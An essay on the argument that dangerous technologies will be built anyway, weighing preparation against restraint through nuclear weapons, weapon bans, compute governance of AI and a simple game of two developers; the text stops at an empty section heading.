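# The Inevitability Argument for Risky Technologies: Preparation versus Restraint

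## The argument, its two conclusions and what "inevitable" means

People who work on a dangerous technology often defend the work by saying that someone will build it anyway. Others start from the same prediction and conclude that society should get ready. Both lines of reasoning turn up in debates over nuclear weapons, climate engineering, biology and artificial intelligence (AI). Both rest on an inevitability claim, the statement that someone will develop a technology whatever a given person, firm or state does. An inevitability argument is any argument that uses such a claim as a premise for a conclusion about what someone may or must do. Set out in steps, it usually runs like this:

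1. Someone will develop the technology whatever we do.
2. The technology is dangerous.
3. Our refusal to develop it would not prevent the danger.
4. Therefore (a) we may develop it ourselves, or (b) we must prepare for it.

The permissive conclusion (step 4a) is "It will be built anyway, so we may build it," and the preparatory conclusion (step 4b) is "It will be built anyway, so we must get ready for it."

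In the early 2000s the fertility researcher Panayiotis Zavos told the US Congress that the development of human cloning was inevitable. CBHD's *Human Cloning and the Ethics of Inevitability*, an essay from a Christian bioethics centre, treated such talk as a disguised request for permission. The permissive conclusion also troubles people who write about research policy. In *A problem with societal desirability as a component of responsible research*, Weckert, Rodriguez Valdes and Soltanzadeh (2016) consider ethically doubtful projects that a society wants for itself. The objection to going ahead is plain if the world would be better off without the society doing the work. They focus on the harder case, in which the world would be no better off because another society would do the same work. In that case, they write, "If we don't do it, others will" appears to justify morally dubious conduct.

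In this report, the preparatory conclusion concerns what people should do to reduce harm. A related argument urges people to prepare so that they stay competitive. The philosopher Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, describes how advocates tell firms, teachers and armies that AI will shape the future whether they like it or not, so they can either learn to use it or lose out.

### What each conclusion still needs

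Neither conclusion follows from the inevitability claim alone, because the claim is a prediction and the conclusions are about what people may or ought to do. CBHD points out that terrorism is also inevitable, yet nobody infers that terrorists are blameless. A page from Aberystwyth University on the "technological imperative" shows how easily predictions are confused with claims about what we ought to do. The phrase can mean that if we can do something, we morally ought to do it, operationally must do it, or inevitably will do it, and only the last of these is a prediction.

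A developer needs two premises to reach the permissive conclusion. The first is moral, roughly that a person does no wrong by causing a harm that would have happened anyway. The second is replaceability, that another person or firm would do the same thing, with the same result, if this one refused. "With the same result" is a demanding condition, since a rival might finish later, build something more or less safe, or sell it to different people. Premise 3 leaves out some of these differences. If someone will eventually build the technology, our refusal cannot prevent the danger altogether, but it might still delay or reduce it.

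The preparatory conclusion rests on the premises that preparation would reduce the harm without too great a burden, and that the people in question have a duty to reduce harms that others cause. It does not depend on replaceability, so a hospital that could never build the technology can still have reason to prepare for it, as can a firm that has refused to build it. A person can therefore consistently accept the preparatory conclusion and reject the permissive one. The two conclusions coincide only for someone who believes that the way to prepare is to build or study the dangerous technology oneself, which is anticipatory development.

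*But it will happen anyway* (2009), a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, looks for the most charitable reading of the claim that debating whether to pursue a technology wastes time. One strategic reading is that a campaign against the technology would probably fail, so opponents would do better to spend their effort on limiting the damage. The post accepts this reasoning for moderately wrong practices, but warns that for deeply wrong ones such pragmatism may itself be a moral compromise, even if tragic situations sometimes require it.

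The post's preferred reading is about humility. Many innovations that once seemed repugnant now seem harmless, so people who feel repugnance today should be less sure of themselves. This is reasonable, but it has little to do with inevitability. It is a reason to doubt premise 2, that the technology is dangerous, whether or not anyone is about to build it. It also depends on which cases one remembers. The post mentions forms of eugenics and the experiments of Nazi doctors, which people still condemn.

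### Preparation and restraint

Preparation means acting before a technology arrives to reduce the harm it does afterward. Restraint means not developing a feasible technology, or developing it more slowly. It is voluntary when the developers choose it and imposed when the law requires it.

Fireworks can illustrate preparation, voluntary restraint and imposed restraint. If a much more powerful rocket is likely to reach the shops next autumn, a town can prepare by training extra first-aiders and marking out a safe display ground in the spring. A manufacturer that knows how to make the rocket but chooses not to sell it is exercising voluntary restraint. If the manufacturer drops the rocket because a statute caps the explosive charge, the restraint is imposed.

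The town's preparations reduce the injuries that the rocket causes, while restraint, through the manufacturer's decision or the statute, affects whether and when there is a rocket at all. If a technology is inevitable in the strictest sense, restraint cannot change what arrives and only preparation remains, but restraint may still achieve a good deal if the word is meant more loosely. The argument therefore cannot go further until the sense of "inevitable" is settled.

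### Senses of "inevitable"

"Someone will build it eventually" and "someone will build it by 2035" are different forecasts, and evidence for the first may not support the second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* describes as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every capability the laws of physics allow, includes no deadline. The older argument that inventions come in a fixed order doesn't include one either. In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) argued that productive technology follows one main path, in which the steam-mill must come after the hand-mill and nuclear power after electricity, because an age can build only what its knowledge and workshops allow. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, had trouble making a piston fit its cylinder, and steam could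 not be used industrially until there was a metal-working industry. But Heilbroner denied that this lets anyone write a timetable of discoveries, and he presented the idea as plausible enough to investigate, not as proven.

The claim may also mean either that someone will build the technology or that we will. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor. *Progression of the Inevitable* adds that if discoveries are inevitable, the people who make them should be interchangeable. Such evidence of independent invention supports the claim that someone will build a technology, but not that we will. If anything, it suggests that no particular inventor is needed.

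The usual wording, "it will be built anyway", helps to blur the difference because it leaves out the builder. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a similar omission in essays by AI company leaders about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks. The leaders write "it worked" instead of "we made it work", leaving out the people who made the bet.

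The distinction between "someone" and "us" may also resolve a contradiction that *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) finds in six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stall it. These claims are compatible if the witnesses meant that AI would be built somewhere in the world but that the US could lose its lead. On that reading, though, the law still affects who builds the technology and how, and legislators have reason to care about both.

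A third ambiguity is whether "inevitable" refers to a technology's invention or to its wide use. Hero of Alexandria had a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained, in Heilbroner's phrase, "an expensive toy". The system of interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not take root in either country for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, where the government backed it and labour was expensive. *Technological inevitability* (2008) adds the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder as technologies that existed but never reached full development. Wide use can also be cut back. Eisikovits writes that smartphones had come to seem a fact of life until school districts across the United States began to ban them to protect pupils' attention and mental health.

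CBHD makes this distinction about cloning. In its essay, it accepts that someone somewhere may inevitably clone a human being, but denies that it is settled whether cloning becomes routine, receives federal money or can be patented, and it asks Congress for a ban on those grounds. How much the distinction helps depends on the kind of danger. When the harm comes from mass use, as with cars, there is time to act on the spread. But if a single working copy could do most of the damage, as with a sufficiently dangerous pathogen, the invention itself may already be the main danger.

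Lastly, a forecast can be unconditional or can hold only if present conditions continue. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use this distinction to sort believers in a coming transformation by AI. The "strong" camp considers it certain. They include the science fiction author and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who in 1983 was surer that runaway technological progress would come than of how it would come. The "weak" camp considers the transformation likely under some conditions. Bostrom, whom they put in that camp, named two: present trends in technological development must continue, and machines far more intelligent than people must be feasible. He thought both were probably true but neither was guaranteed. Heilbroner's sequence is also conditional, since he claimed it only for societies interested in developing such technology. He added that rewards and inducements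 partly decide which areas a society's inventors work in.

A conditional forecast can be legitimate, but it is not a reason to leave its conditions unchanged. If firms will build a technology as long as it is profitable, legislators may be able to stop them by making it unprofitable, so the forecast does not show that intervention is useless.

### How the argument slides

Most evidence for inevitability claims supports the weak sense, that someone will eventually develop the technology if people keep trying. Premise 3 needs the strong sense, that the technology will come soon and in much the same form whatever we do. The argument goes wrong when a speaker establishes the weak sense and then reasons as if they had shown the strong one. Speaker and audience can both miss the shift because "inevitable" covers both senses.

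Statements in the Senate hearings that Leach studied could lead to such a slide. William Dally of the chip maker NVIDIA testified that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", arguing that AI algorithms are published and that software can travel anywhere at the press of a button. Those are good reasons to think that nobody can recall the AI that existed then, but they have little bearing on the next system, which somebody still had to pay for and train. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, spoke of that future work as inevitable. He said of the experts' call for a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with no rules and few law enforcers.

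This may have been sound as a forecast. But the senator's own explanation for why a pause would fail was the absence of rules, and making rules is a senator's job. Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability directly shaped how the senators understood their role. The transcripts do not quite establish that. Dally spoke at a later hearing than the one where Blumenthal made his remark, although Senator Cory Booker had used the genie metaphor at the first hearing. Blumenthal could also have reached an ordinary political judgement about his colleagues without any theory of technology. The hearings do show the two claims being used together without anyone distinguishing them.

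### Five developers: a worked example

An event can be nearly certain while its date still depends on what people choose. For example, suppose five developers are working on a technology, and each has an independent 10% chance of succeeding in any given year. The chance that all five fail in a year is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. The expected wait is one divided by that yearly chance, or about 2.4 years.

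If one developer abstains, the yearly chance falls to 34% and the expected wait rises to 2.9 years. If four abstain, the remaining developer has a 10% chance each year, and the expected wait is 10 years. Even then, the technology is about 96% likely to arrive within 30 years.

| Developers at work | Chance of success in a given year | Expected wait | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival within 30 years |
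|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 41% | 2.4 years | 93% | over 99.9% |
| Four | 34% | 2.9 years | 88% | over 99.9% |
| One | 10% | 10 years | 41% | 96% |
| None | 0% | never | 0% | 0% |

Whether the technology can fairly be called inevitable depends on the time horizon. In the 30-year column, the word fits as long as at least one developer carries on. It doesn't fit in the five-year column, where the likelihood of arrival ranges from 93% down to 41% depending on how many developers hold back.

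The example also distinguishes unilateral restraint, where one developer abstains whatever the others do, from coordinated restraint, where several agree to abstain. The average delay is a little under six months if one developer abstains, but more than seven and a half years if four abstain together. Whether the benefits of either delay outweigh its drawbacks depends on how people use the time, and even half a year may be worthwhile if a vaccine or a safety standard is nearly ready.

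Here too, the chance that someone succeeds differs from the chance that we do. With all five developers at work, it is practically certain that at least one will succeed within 30 years, but the chance that a particular developer is among those who succeed in the first year in which anyone does is about 24%.

The figures assume that each developer has a 10% chance of success every year, regardless of how the others do or what happened in earlier years. Real projects break these assumptions, with effects in different directions. If all five developers are stuck on the same missing piece of science, they tend to fail together, and having five speeds up arrival less, compared with one, than the table suggests. If they learn from each other's results, one withdrawal slows the rest and delays arrival by more than six months. If the abstainer's staff and investors move to its rivals, its withdrawal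 may delay arrival by almost nothing. The table also treats the five developers as equal, but one far ahead of the others would delay arrival more by stopping. The table is therefore not an estimate for any actual technology, and shows only that a technology can be almost certain to arrive eventually without its date being fixed.

### Determinism and momentum

Writers on this subject often bring in two ideas from the history of technology, and both differ from the prediction that someone will build a given technology.

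The historian of technology Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, defines technological determinism as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change. He criticises the belief for ignoring the values and social changes that shape technology in turn. One of his examples is the expectation that Western television would determine attitudes to capitalism in Eastern Europe. Determinism in this sense is about how technology affects societies once it exists. According to Aberystwyth University, some critics use the term simply for the inevitability of technical development, which is one source of the confusion.

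A forecaster can predict that a technology will be built without being a determinist. Predicting that firms will build a certain weapon because governments will pay for it, for example, explains the technology by social causes, which is nearly the opposite of determinism. So refuting determinism, as Hughes and many other historians have tried to do, does not refute the prediction. *Technological inevitability* points out that the main American railway lines could have made St. Louis the hub of the central United States instead of Chicago. That is evidence against a single destined outcome, but it hardly shows that America might have gone without railways.

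Heilbroner held a milder view, which he called "soft determinism", a phrase borrowed from William James. He thought the level of technology strongly shapes how a society organises its work, while education, wages and policy also shape the machines. Determinism might matter even if it is false, because influential people's belief in it has real consequences, as Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen remark in a line that opens Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026).

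Hughes's own idea, technological momentum, is that people can steer a large technical system, such as an electricity network, fairly freely while it is young. As the system grows, it gathers suppliers, trained staff, habits and sunk costs, and changing its direction becomes expensive. The essay *Momentum* uses the American car to illustrate the closely related idea of path dependence, in which a choice alters its surroundings until the alternatives are no longer practical. Americans built remote suburbs around the car and dismantled public transport. Returning to buses and trolleys is now impractical because the dense cities they served well no longer exist.

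Momentum can make a system look as if it was inevitable from the start, even though early decisions set its course. It supports the claim that a mature system is hard to stop, and it is also a reason to decide early. It gives much less support to the claim that a technology is hard to stop when it exists only as a design. But the organisations that would build the technology may be large and old enough to have momentum of their own. An industry that already has factories, staff and investors may be hard to turn away from its next product, even before anyone has made it.

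## Do feasible technologies always get built?

### The technological completion conjecture

The technological completion conjecture is the most careful form of the weak inevitability claim, that someone will eventually build a technology. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

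The looser version on EA Forum omits the words "important basic" and so covers every capability that physics allows. Taken literally, that version is almost certainly false. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while any civilisation has limited time and materials, so there must be fairly simple machines that nobody will ever build. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting because the conjecture is about what people become able to do, not about particular devices. For example, people can still cross the ocean by air even if nobody builds another passenger airship.

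Bostrom takes the conjecture seriously because he thinks neglect rarely lasts. As long as general research goes on, people may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or instruments and understanding may improve until a tiny effort is enough. Sandberg's example of Charles Babbage illustrates the indirect route. Babbage conceived a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s. The workshops of his day could probably have made it, but engineers built most of it only in 1991, long after electronic computers had supplied the capability.

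The conjecture could still be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach with any amount of work. Or people might be able to develop something and never do so, even though research continues elsewhere, as advocates of permanent restraint hope. Bostrom also notes that someone can accept the conjecture but doubt that its condition, continued scientific effort, will hold.

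Even if true, the conjecture leaves open when and in what order people invent technologies, and whether they use them. Bostrom allows that if history were re-run, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or inventions might come only in a slow trickle. Order can matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after long sea voyages rather than before, and thinks the other order would have prevented the great epidemics in the New World.

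Bostrom returned to the conjecture in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). The introductory post *Differential technological development* reproduces the relevant passages. He imagines a policymaker who proposes to cut funding for a risky field, and scientists who reply that cuts are futile because somebody, somewhere will do the work. He remarks that scientists almost never use this argument against a budget increase. He answers that the harm a technology does also depends on "when it is developed, by whom, and in what context", and that funding can change all of these. This reasoning underlies differential technology development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones.

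The conjecture has no deadline, so no historical case can refute it. People might still build any technology they have so far declined to build. Historical cases can test the stronger claim that people fairly soon build whatever is feasible and tempting, and premise 3 of the inevitability argument needs something like that claim.

### Nuclear weapons

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists many cases against the claim that feasible technologies always get built. He argues that states and firms have often delayed or abandoned strategically promising technologies, including some that people at the time considered inevitable. He notes, for example, that governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered.

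Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than forecasters in the early 1960s expected. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, describes their predictions in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had so far resisted making a bomb once it was physically able to. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. He was drawing on a secret study that predicted eight newcomers by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them (China, India, South Africa and Israel) eventually built the bomb. After India's test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow. Since then only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired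 nuclear weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads.

The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as a programme. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that at least explored building nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a weapons programme and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. (A summary of Bleek on the co-publisher's site gives 16 launched programmes.) About two-thirds of the countries that explored the idea never got a bomb, which supports Maas, but about six in ten of those that launched a programme succeeded. Most of the countries that never got a bomb stopped before launching a programme.

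In the Asterisk essay, Robichaud concludes that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages of nuclear weapons and chose not to build them, and that other governments tried to influence both. The United States and the Soviet Union protected allies that gave up nuclear ambitions. After 1974 the exporting countries agreed on which equipment needed international safeguards. States that cheated risked sanctions, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria. Robichaud describes the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as at first more a signal than a barrier, and France, China and several states with active weapons programmes stayed out of it.

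Fear of nuclear proliferation helped to limit it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) describes the old belief that civilian reactors would lead to more nuclear-armed states as partly a "self-defeating prophecy". Worried policymakers intervened, so a country with a civilian programme faced a greater risk of having a secret weapons project detected and had more to lose from sanctions.

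Some countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to, which is good evidence against the claim that every country able to build a technology will build it. It isn't evidence against the claim that someone will, because the bomb existed before any of this restraint began. By the end of the Cold War, the two superpowers were targeting each other with 57,000 weapons. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, which may count as a good result, but the same number would be a failure for a technology with which a single builder could cause a global catastrophe.

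### Weapons that armies did without

Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Death Dust*, a history of these weapons by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, reports that some early observers considered them "horrific but inevitable". At least three states tested them, and Iraq built three prototypes in the 1980s, but there is no evidence that any country put them into service. A treaty was not the reason, since a joint US and Soviet draft ban failed to win international support.

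*Death Dust*, Kaplan's interview with three writers of the book of the same name, explains why states have not deployed radiological weapons. The weapons were hard to make and maintain, and they looked less useful to armies than chemical or nuclear weapons. The American programme had no dedicated production of its chosen radioactive isotope, tantalum-182, and the government gave priority to plutonium for bombs. American officials also knew too little about the Soviet programme to feel threatened by it. The explanation hardly mentions moral restraint. Radiological weapons are therefore evidence against the claim that states will deploy any weapon they can make, but they provide little evidence about whether states would give up a weapon they wanted. Potter and colleagues also warn that the abstention may not last indefinitely.

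The end of military weather control has a similar weakness as evidence. Maas credits treaties with ending the Vietnam-era programmes, and a 1977 convention prohibits military weather modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. But Sandberg notes that cloud seeding in the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable, and that nobody has since made weather modification useful to an army. Governments therefore gave up a technology that barely worked. The ban may also have discouraged research that might have made it work, but this case doesn't show whether it did.

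Maas's list includes a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed in July 1954 at a secret meeting of advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission. *An unearthly spectacle* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021) describes the plan, in which a 1,000-megaton device called Gnomon would set off a 10,000-megaton device called Sundial. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Sundial would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. According to the minutes, one adviser was shocked by the idea of a weapon that would contaminate the earth, and another wondered how much of the laboratory's effort was going into it.

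Teller's laboratory at Livermore kept working on Gnomon for several years after the advisers' reaction and planned to test a prototype in 1956, according to History News Network, but the test never took place. Sundial comes closest of these cases to a feasible technology that nobody has built. Still, it would have been a much larger version of an existing weapon, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a separate "important basic capability". It was also probably of little military use, because smaller bombs could already destroy any ordinary target.

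Blinding lasers are better evidence, because their production appeared imminent. In October 1995 the United Nations issued a protocol that bars its parties from using weapons designed to blind people, and it came into force in July 1998. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, this was the first time since 1868, when states outlawed exploding bullets, that they had banned a weapon of military interest before its first use in battle. Sandberg reports broad support for the protocol and little interest in the weapons, though armies have developed lasers that dazzle people, which may partly get around it. Governments agreed to give up a feasible weapon in advance, which counts against the idea that a weapon's use is inevitable once it is nearly ready. They did not necessarily give up the capability, since a country with a laser industry could presumably still make such a weapon.

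### Bans that failed

Sandberg's chapter also lists bans that achieved little. In the 1990s the US government used export controls to limit the spread of strong encryption, because it worried about crime and national security. People can copy encryption algorithms and code across borders almost for free, and the growth of online trade made the controls even harder to enforce.

File sharing continued despite prosecution around the world. Development of the technology has slowed, but Sandberg attributes this to cheap and convenient streaming services. If that is right, streaming did more than prosecution to slow it.

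Drug crime has perhaps received more police and court attention than any other kind of crime, yet recreational drugs are still widely made and used. The bans drastically reduced scientific research on what the drugs do, while criminals found new ways to make fentanyl and designed new drugs to fall outside the legal definitions. Sandberg concludes that bans generally affect research and commerce more than the technology itself, since researchers and companies have reputations and funding to lose and criminals are already breaking the law. So a ban can remove the most careful people from a field.

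Research can also continue under a partial ban if other funders support it. In 1996 Congress stopped federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, which blocked most federal work on embryonic stem cells. Private funders continued, and several states paid for research to keep it from moving abroad. This is a fairly clear case of replaceability, and it supports the claim that someone will do the work. It also shows that a ban on funding is much weaker than a ban on the research.

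### When bans work

Sandberg concludes from cases like these that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when its use is obvious, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when there are many different regulators, developers or customers. The table applies these conditions to nuclear weapons and strong encryption.

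| Condition for a successful ban | Nuclear weapons | Strong encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Large, expensive, visible infrastructure | Yes. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which come from specialised plants. | No. It is software, which anyone can copy. |
| Few who want it | Not at first. From the 1950s a dozen countries seriously considered or pursued the bomb. Interest fell as allies offered protection and sanctions raised the price. | No. Businesses and private citizens all over the world had uses for it. |
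| Single point of decision and enforcement | Partly. Two superpowers and a small group of exporters could act together. | No. American export law could not control foreign programmers. |

In the nuclear column, only the need for large plants comes from physics. Governments changed how many countries wanted the bomb, and they built the means of enforcement over several decades. So a technology that fails some of the conditions today may meet them later if governments work at it. Governments had much less to work with in the case of encryption.

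Sandberg drew the conditions from these same cases, so the good fit in both columns is weak evidence for them. A fairer test is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by dispersing aerosols in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion. Many countries could afford that, and no single authority could forbid it. Full deployment would be obvious to everyone, which would make a ban easier, but a small experiment would not be. Sandberg's conditions therefore suggest that at least the research is hard to prevent, but climate scientists and campaigners effectively prevented it, mostly without any law.

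Sandberg's conditions leave out social norms within a scientific community, which can be powerful while a field is small but can also give way quickly. Once the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold within two years, though the norm against experiments lasted longer than the norm against publishing.

Zavos told Congress that human cloning was inevitable. Most countries banned reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg thinks the restriction has held simply because demand is so low. He warns that "none of the bans have been watertight" in any of his examples, and he expects somebody to develop cheap and deadly technologies sooner or later, whatever the law says.

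### How far to trust the record

Maas thinks that his survey underestimates how often people have held back, because weapons that nobody built get far less attention than weapons that exist. Radiological weapons show how thoroughly a project can be forgotten. Potter and colleagues found no earlier comparative study of the programmes, and some of the international inspectors who had investigated Iraq's weapons, including very senior ones, did not know the details of its radiological work or remembered them poorly. Other abandoned projects have presumably left even less behind. Explanations of the known cases can be distorted too. When a government drops a project, observers later tend to assume that the technology could never have worked, and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

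This argument is reasonable but limited. Obscure projects may be obscure because they were poor ideas, so a complete record would probably include many more engineering and budget failures as well as more cases of restraint. The reasons Maas gives for abandonment are mixed. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of cost as well as risk, and French hovertrains because of conflicts of interest within the state elite. By his account, concern about risks, treaties or public opinion was the genuine motive in only "a few cases". Maas set out to collect examples of restraint, and nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how many feasible and attractive technologies people considered over the same period.

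AI Impacts, a research group, tried to address the problem of motive by considering only technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, separates three cases that its staff have investigated from a longer set of merely plausible ones. The investigated cases are geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Italy banned nuclear power, and AI Impacts estimates that American safety rules raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. Researchers ran the first challenge trial for a COVID-19 vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route, although earlier trials might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner.

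These cases show that people sometimes give up valuable things, but AI Impacts questions whether any one company or country could have captured the value. A drug company does not collect the full value of the lives that an earlier vaccine saves, so the profit it gave up may have been closer to ten billion dollars than to a trillion. The cases also concern use more than invention, since engineers had already built nuclear power stations and challenge trials were an established method. But limiting use can slow development too. AI Impacts argues that because countries built fewer reactors after about 1970, engineers learned more slowly how to build them cheaply and safely, which made reactors even less attractive.

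The remaining difficulty is that many of Maas's examples are technologies that were delayed but eventually built. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, lost it to petrol cars, and are now common again. Research on neural networks may have lost decades because early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach to AI, but most AI today uses neural networks.

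Bostrom's conjecture would lead one to expect all of this. A long delay refutes the claim that a technology will be built soon, though not the claim that it will be built eventually, and most people who face a dangerous technology have reason to care about the difference. If the neural network delay had been deliberate and people had used it for safety research, they would have gained decades of preparation, and the conjecture would still hold.

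### Artificial intelligence

Maas does not think the history makes restraint easy for AI. Individual states or agencies seem to have found it easier to stop a project on their own when it was far from any payoff and had nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, when a single institution owned it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 Maas judged these features absent or weaker in AI, and thought that AI also lacked many of the features that had made coordinated weapons bans possible. The point about profit has become stronger since, because AI companies sell each model while they work on the next.

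Researchers have looked to nuclear weapons for guidance more than to any other precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. The works agree that the two cases differ greatly, because AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and no equivalent of Hiroshima has created agreement about the danger. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because of the failures in nuclear governance. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. On one account that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead could meet the same response.

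Robichaud is encouraged by the slow growth of the nuclear regime, which took three decades and several alarms to become strong. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is less hopeful about this history, since there may not be decades to build institutions for AI. It also reports a comparison of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, which found that none is a perfect model for AI.

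Several of the works that Hatz reviews propose controlling specialised computer chips the way nuclear inspectors control uranium and plutonium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) gives one reason to prefer this to testing what AI systems can do. Inspectors need to be as capable as the people they inspect to check a system's capabilities, but not to check physical material. However, chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive.

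As of late 2026, AI meets the first of Sandberg's conditions better than Maas's essay might suggest. A few companies, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the lead, develop the most capable models, and training them takes very large data centres. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, and that a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end ones. Large data centres are hard to hide, but AI Impacts points out that one training an AI may be difficult to tell apart from one updating a search engine. AI meets the other conditions less well, because demand is enormous and no single authority can decide for both the United States and China.

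Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraint, thinks that even the favourable condition may not last. Smugglers can hide chips, and governments that expect a ban may stockpile them. Better algorithms also cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to estimates that Barnett cites. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips to train today, and inspectors cannot find clusters of 100 chips or fewer, the requirement would have to fall a thousandfold for developers to escape notice. That would take a little over six years at the slowest rate and about 20 months at the fastest. These figures are a rough illustration, not a forecast, because they assume that progress continues at the same pace and that training takes equally long on the smaller cluster.

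Copying is a more immediate problem. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are also easy to move, since those of the top open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. By Sandberg's conditions, training a frontier model today resembles enriching uranium, while a published model resembles encryption software. Barnett thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. Even a developer that kept such a model private and then deleted it might be unable to prove to other countries that no copy remained. Barnett therefore argues that governments would find it far easier to prevent such a model from being trained than to contain it afterwards.

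## What changes when people believe a technology is inevitable

Governments will try to prevent the training of a dangerous AI model only if they think they can succeed. If officials are convinced that someone will train it regardless, they have little reason to set up the inspections that might have stopped it, so their belief helps bring about the outcome they expect. The same can happen among developers when each one builds because it expects the others to. Belief can also help prevent the expected outcome, as when fear of nuclear proliferation led governments to limit it. A simple game shows when believing a technology is inevitable helps make it so and when the belief makes no difference.

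### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B can each build a risky technology or refrain. They choose at the same time, without knowing each other's choice, and neither can hold the other to an agreement. Each cares only about its own payoff, a number for how good it considers the outcome.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
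| A builds | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

This game has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. If both refrain, switching to building would lower a developer's payoff from 4 to 3, and if both build, switching to refraining would lower it from 2 to 0. Both developers prefer that both refrain, but each will refrain only if it expects the other to.

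Let p be the probability A assigns to B refraining. Refraining is worth 4p to A, because A gets 4 if B refrains and nothing if B builds. Building is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Refraining is better when 4p is greater than 2 + p, so A should refrain only if p is above two thirds.

Someone who believes B will inevitably build, no matter what A does, takes p to be zero and concludes that A should build. If B reasons the same way about A, both build, and each gets 2 when it could have had 4. Each can then point to the other's project as proof that the forecast was right. It was right, but a forecast of restraint would also have come true if both had believed it.

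A much weaker belief has the same effect. A developer that is 60% confident in the other's restraint still does slightly better by building (2.6 against 2.4), and so does one that thinks the other is equally likely to build or hold back. Even if A thinks the inevitability claim is nonsense, A should build if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that B believes the claim and will build for that reason. A claim that everyone has heard can therefore start a race among people who privately doubt it.

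Restraint is harder when there are more rivals. Suppose A has four rivals and loses the benefit of refraining if any one of them builds the technology. A must now be more than two-thirds confident that all four will refrain. If their decisions are independent, A must be just over 90% sure of each one.

### When belief makes no difference

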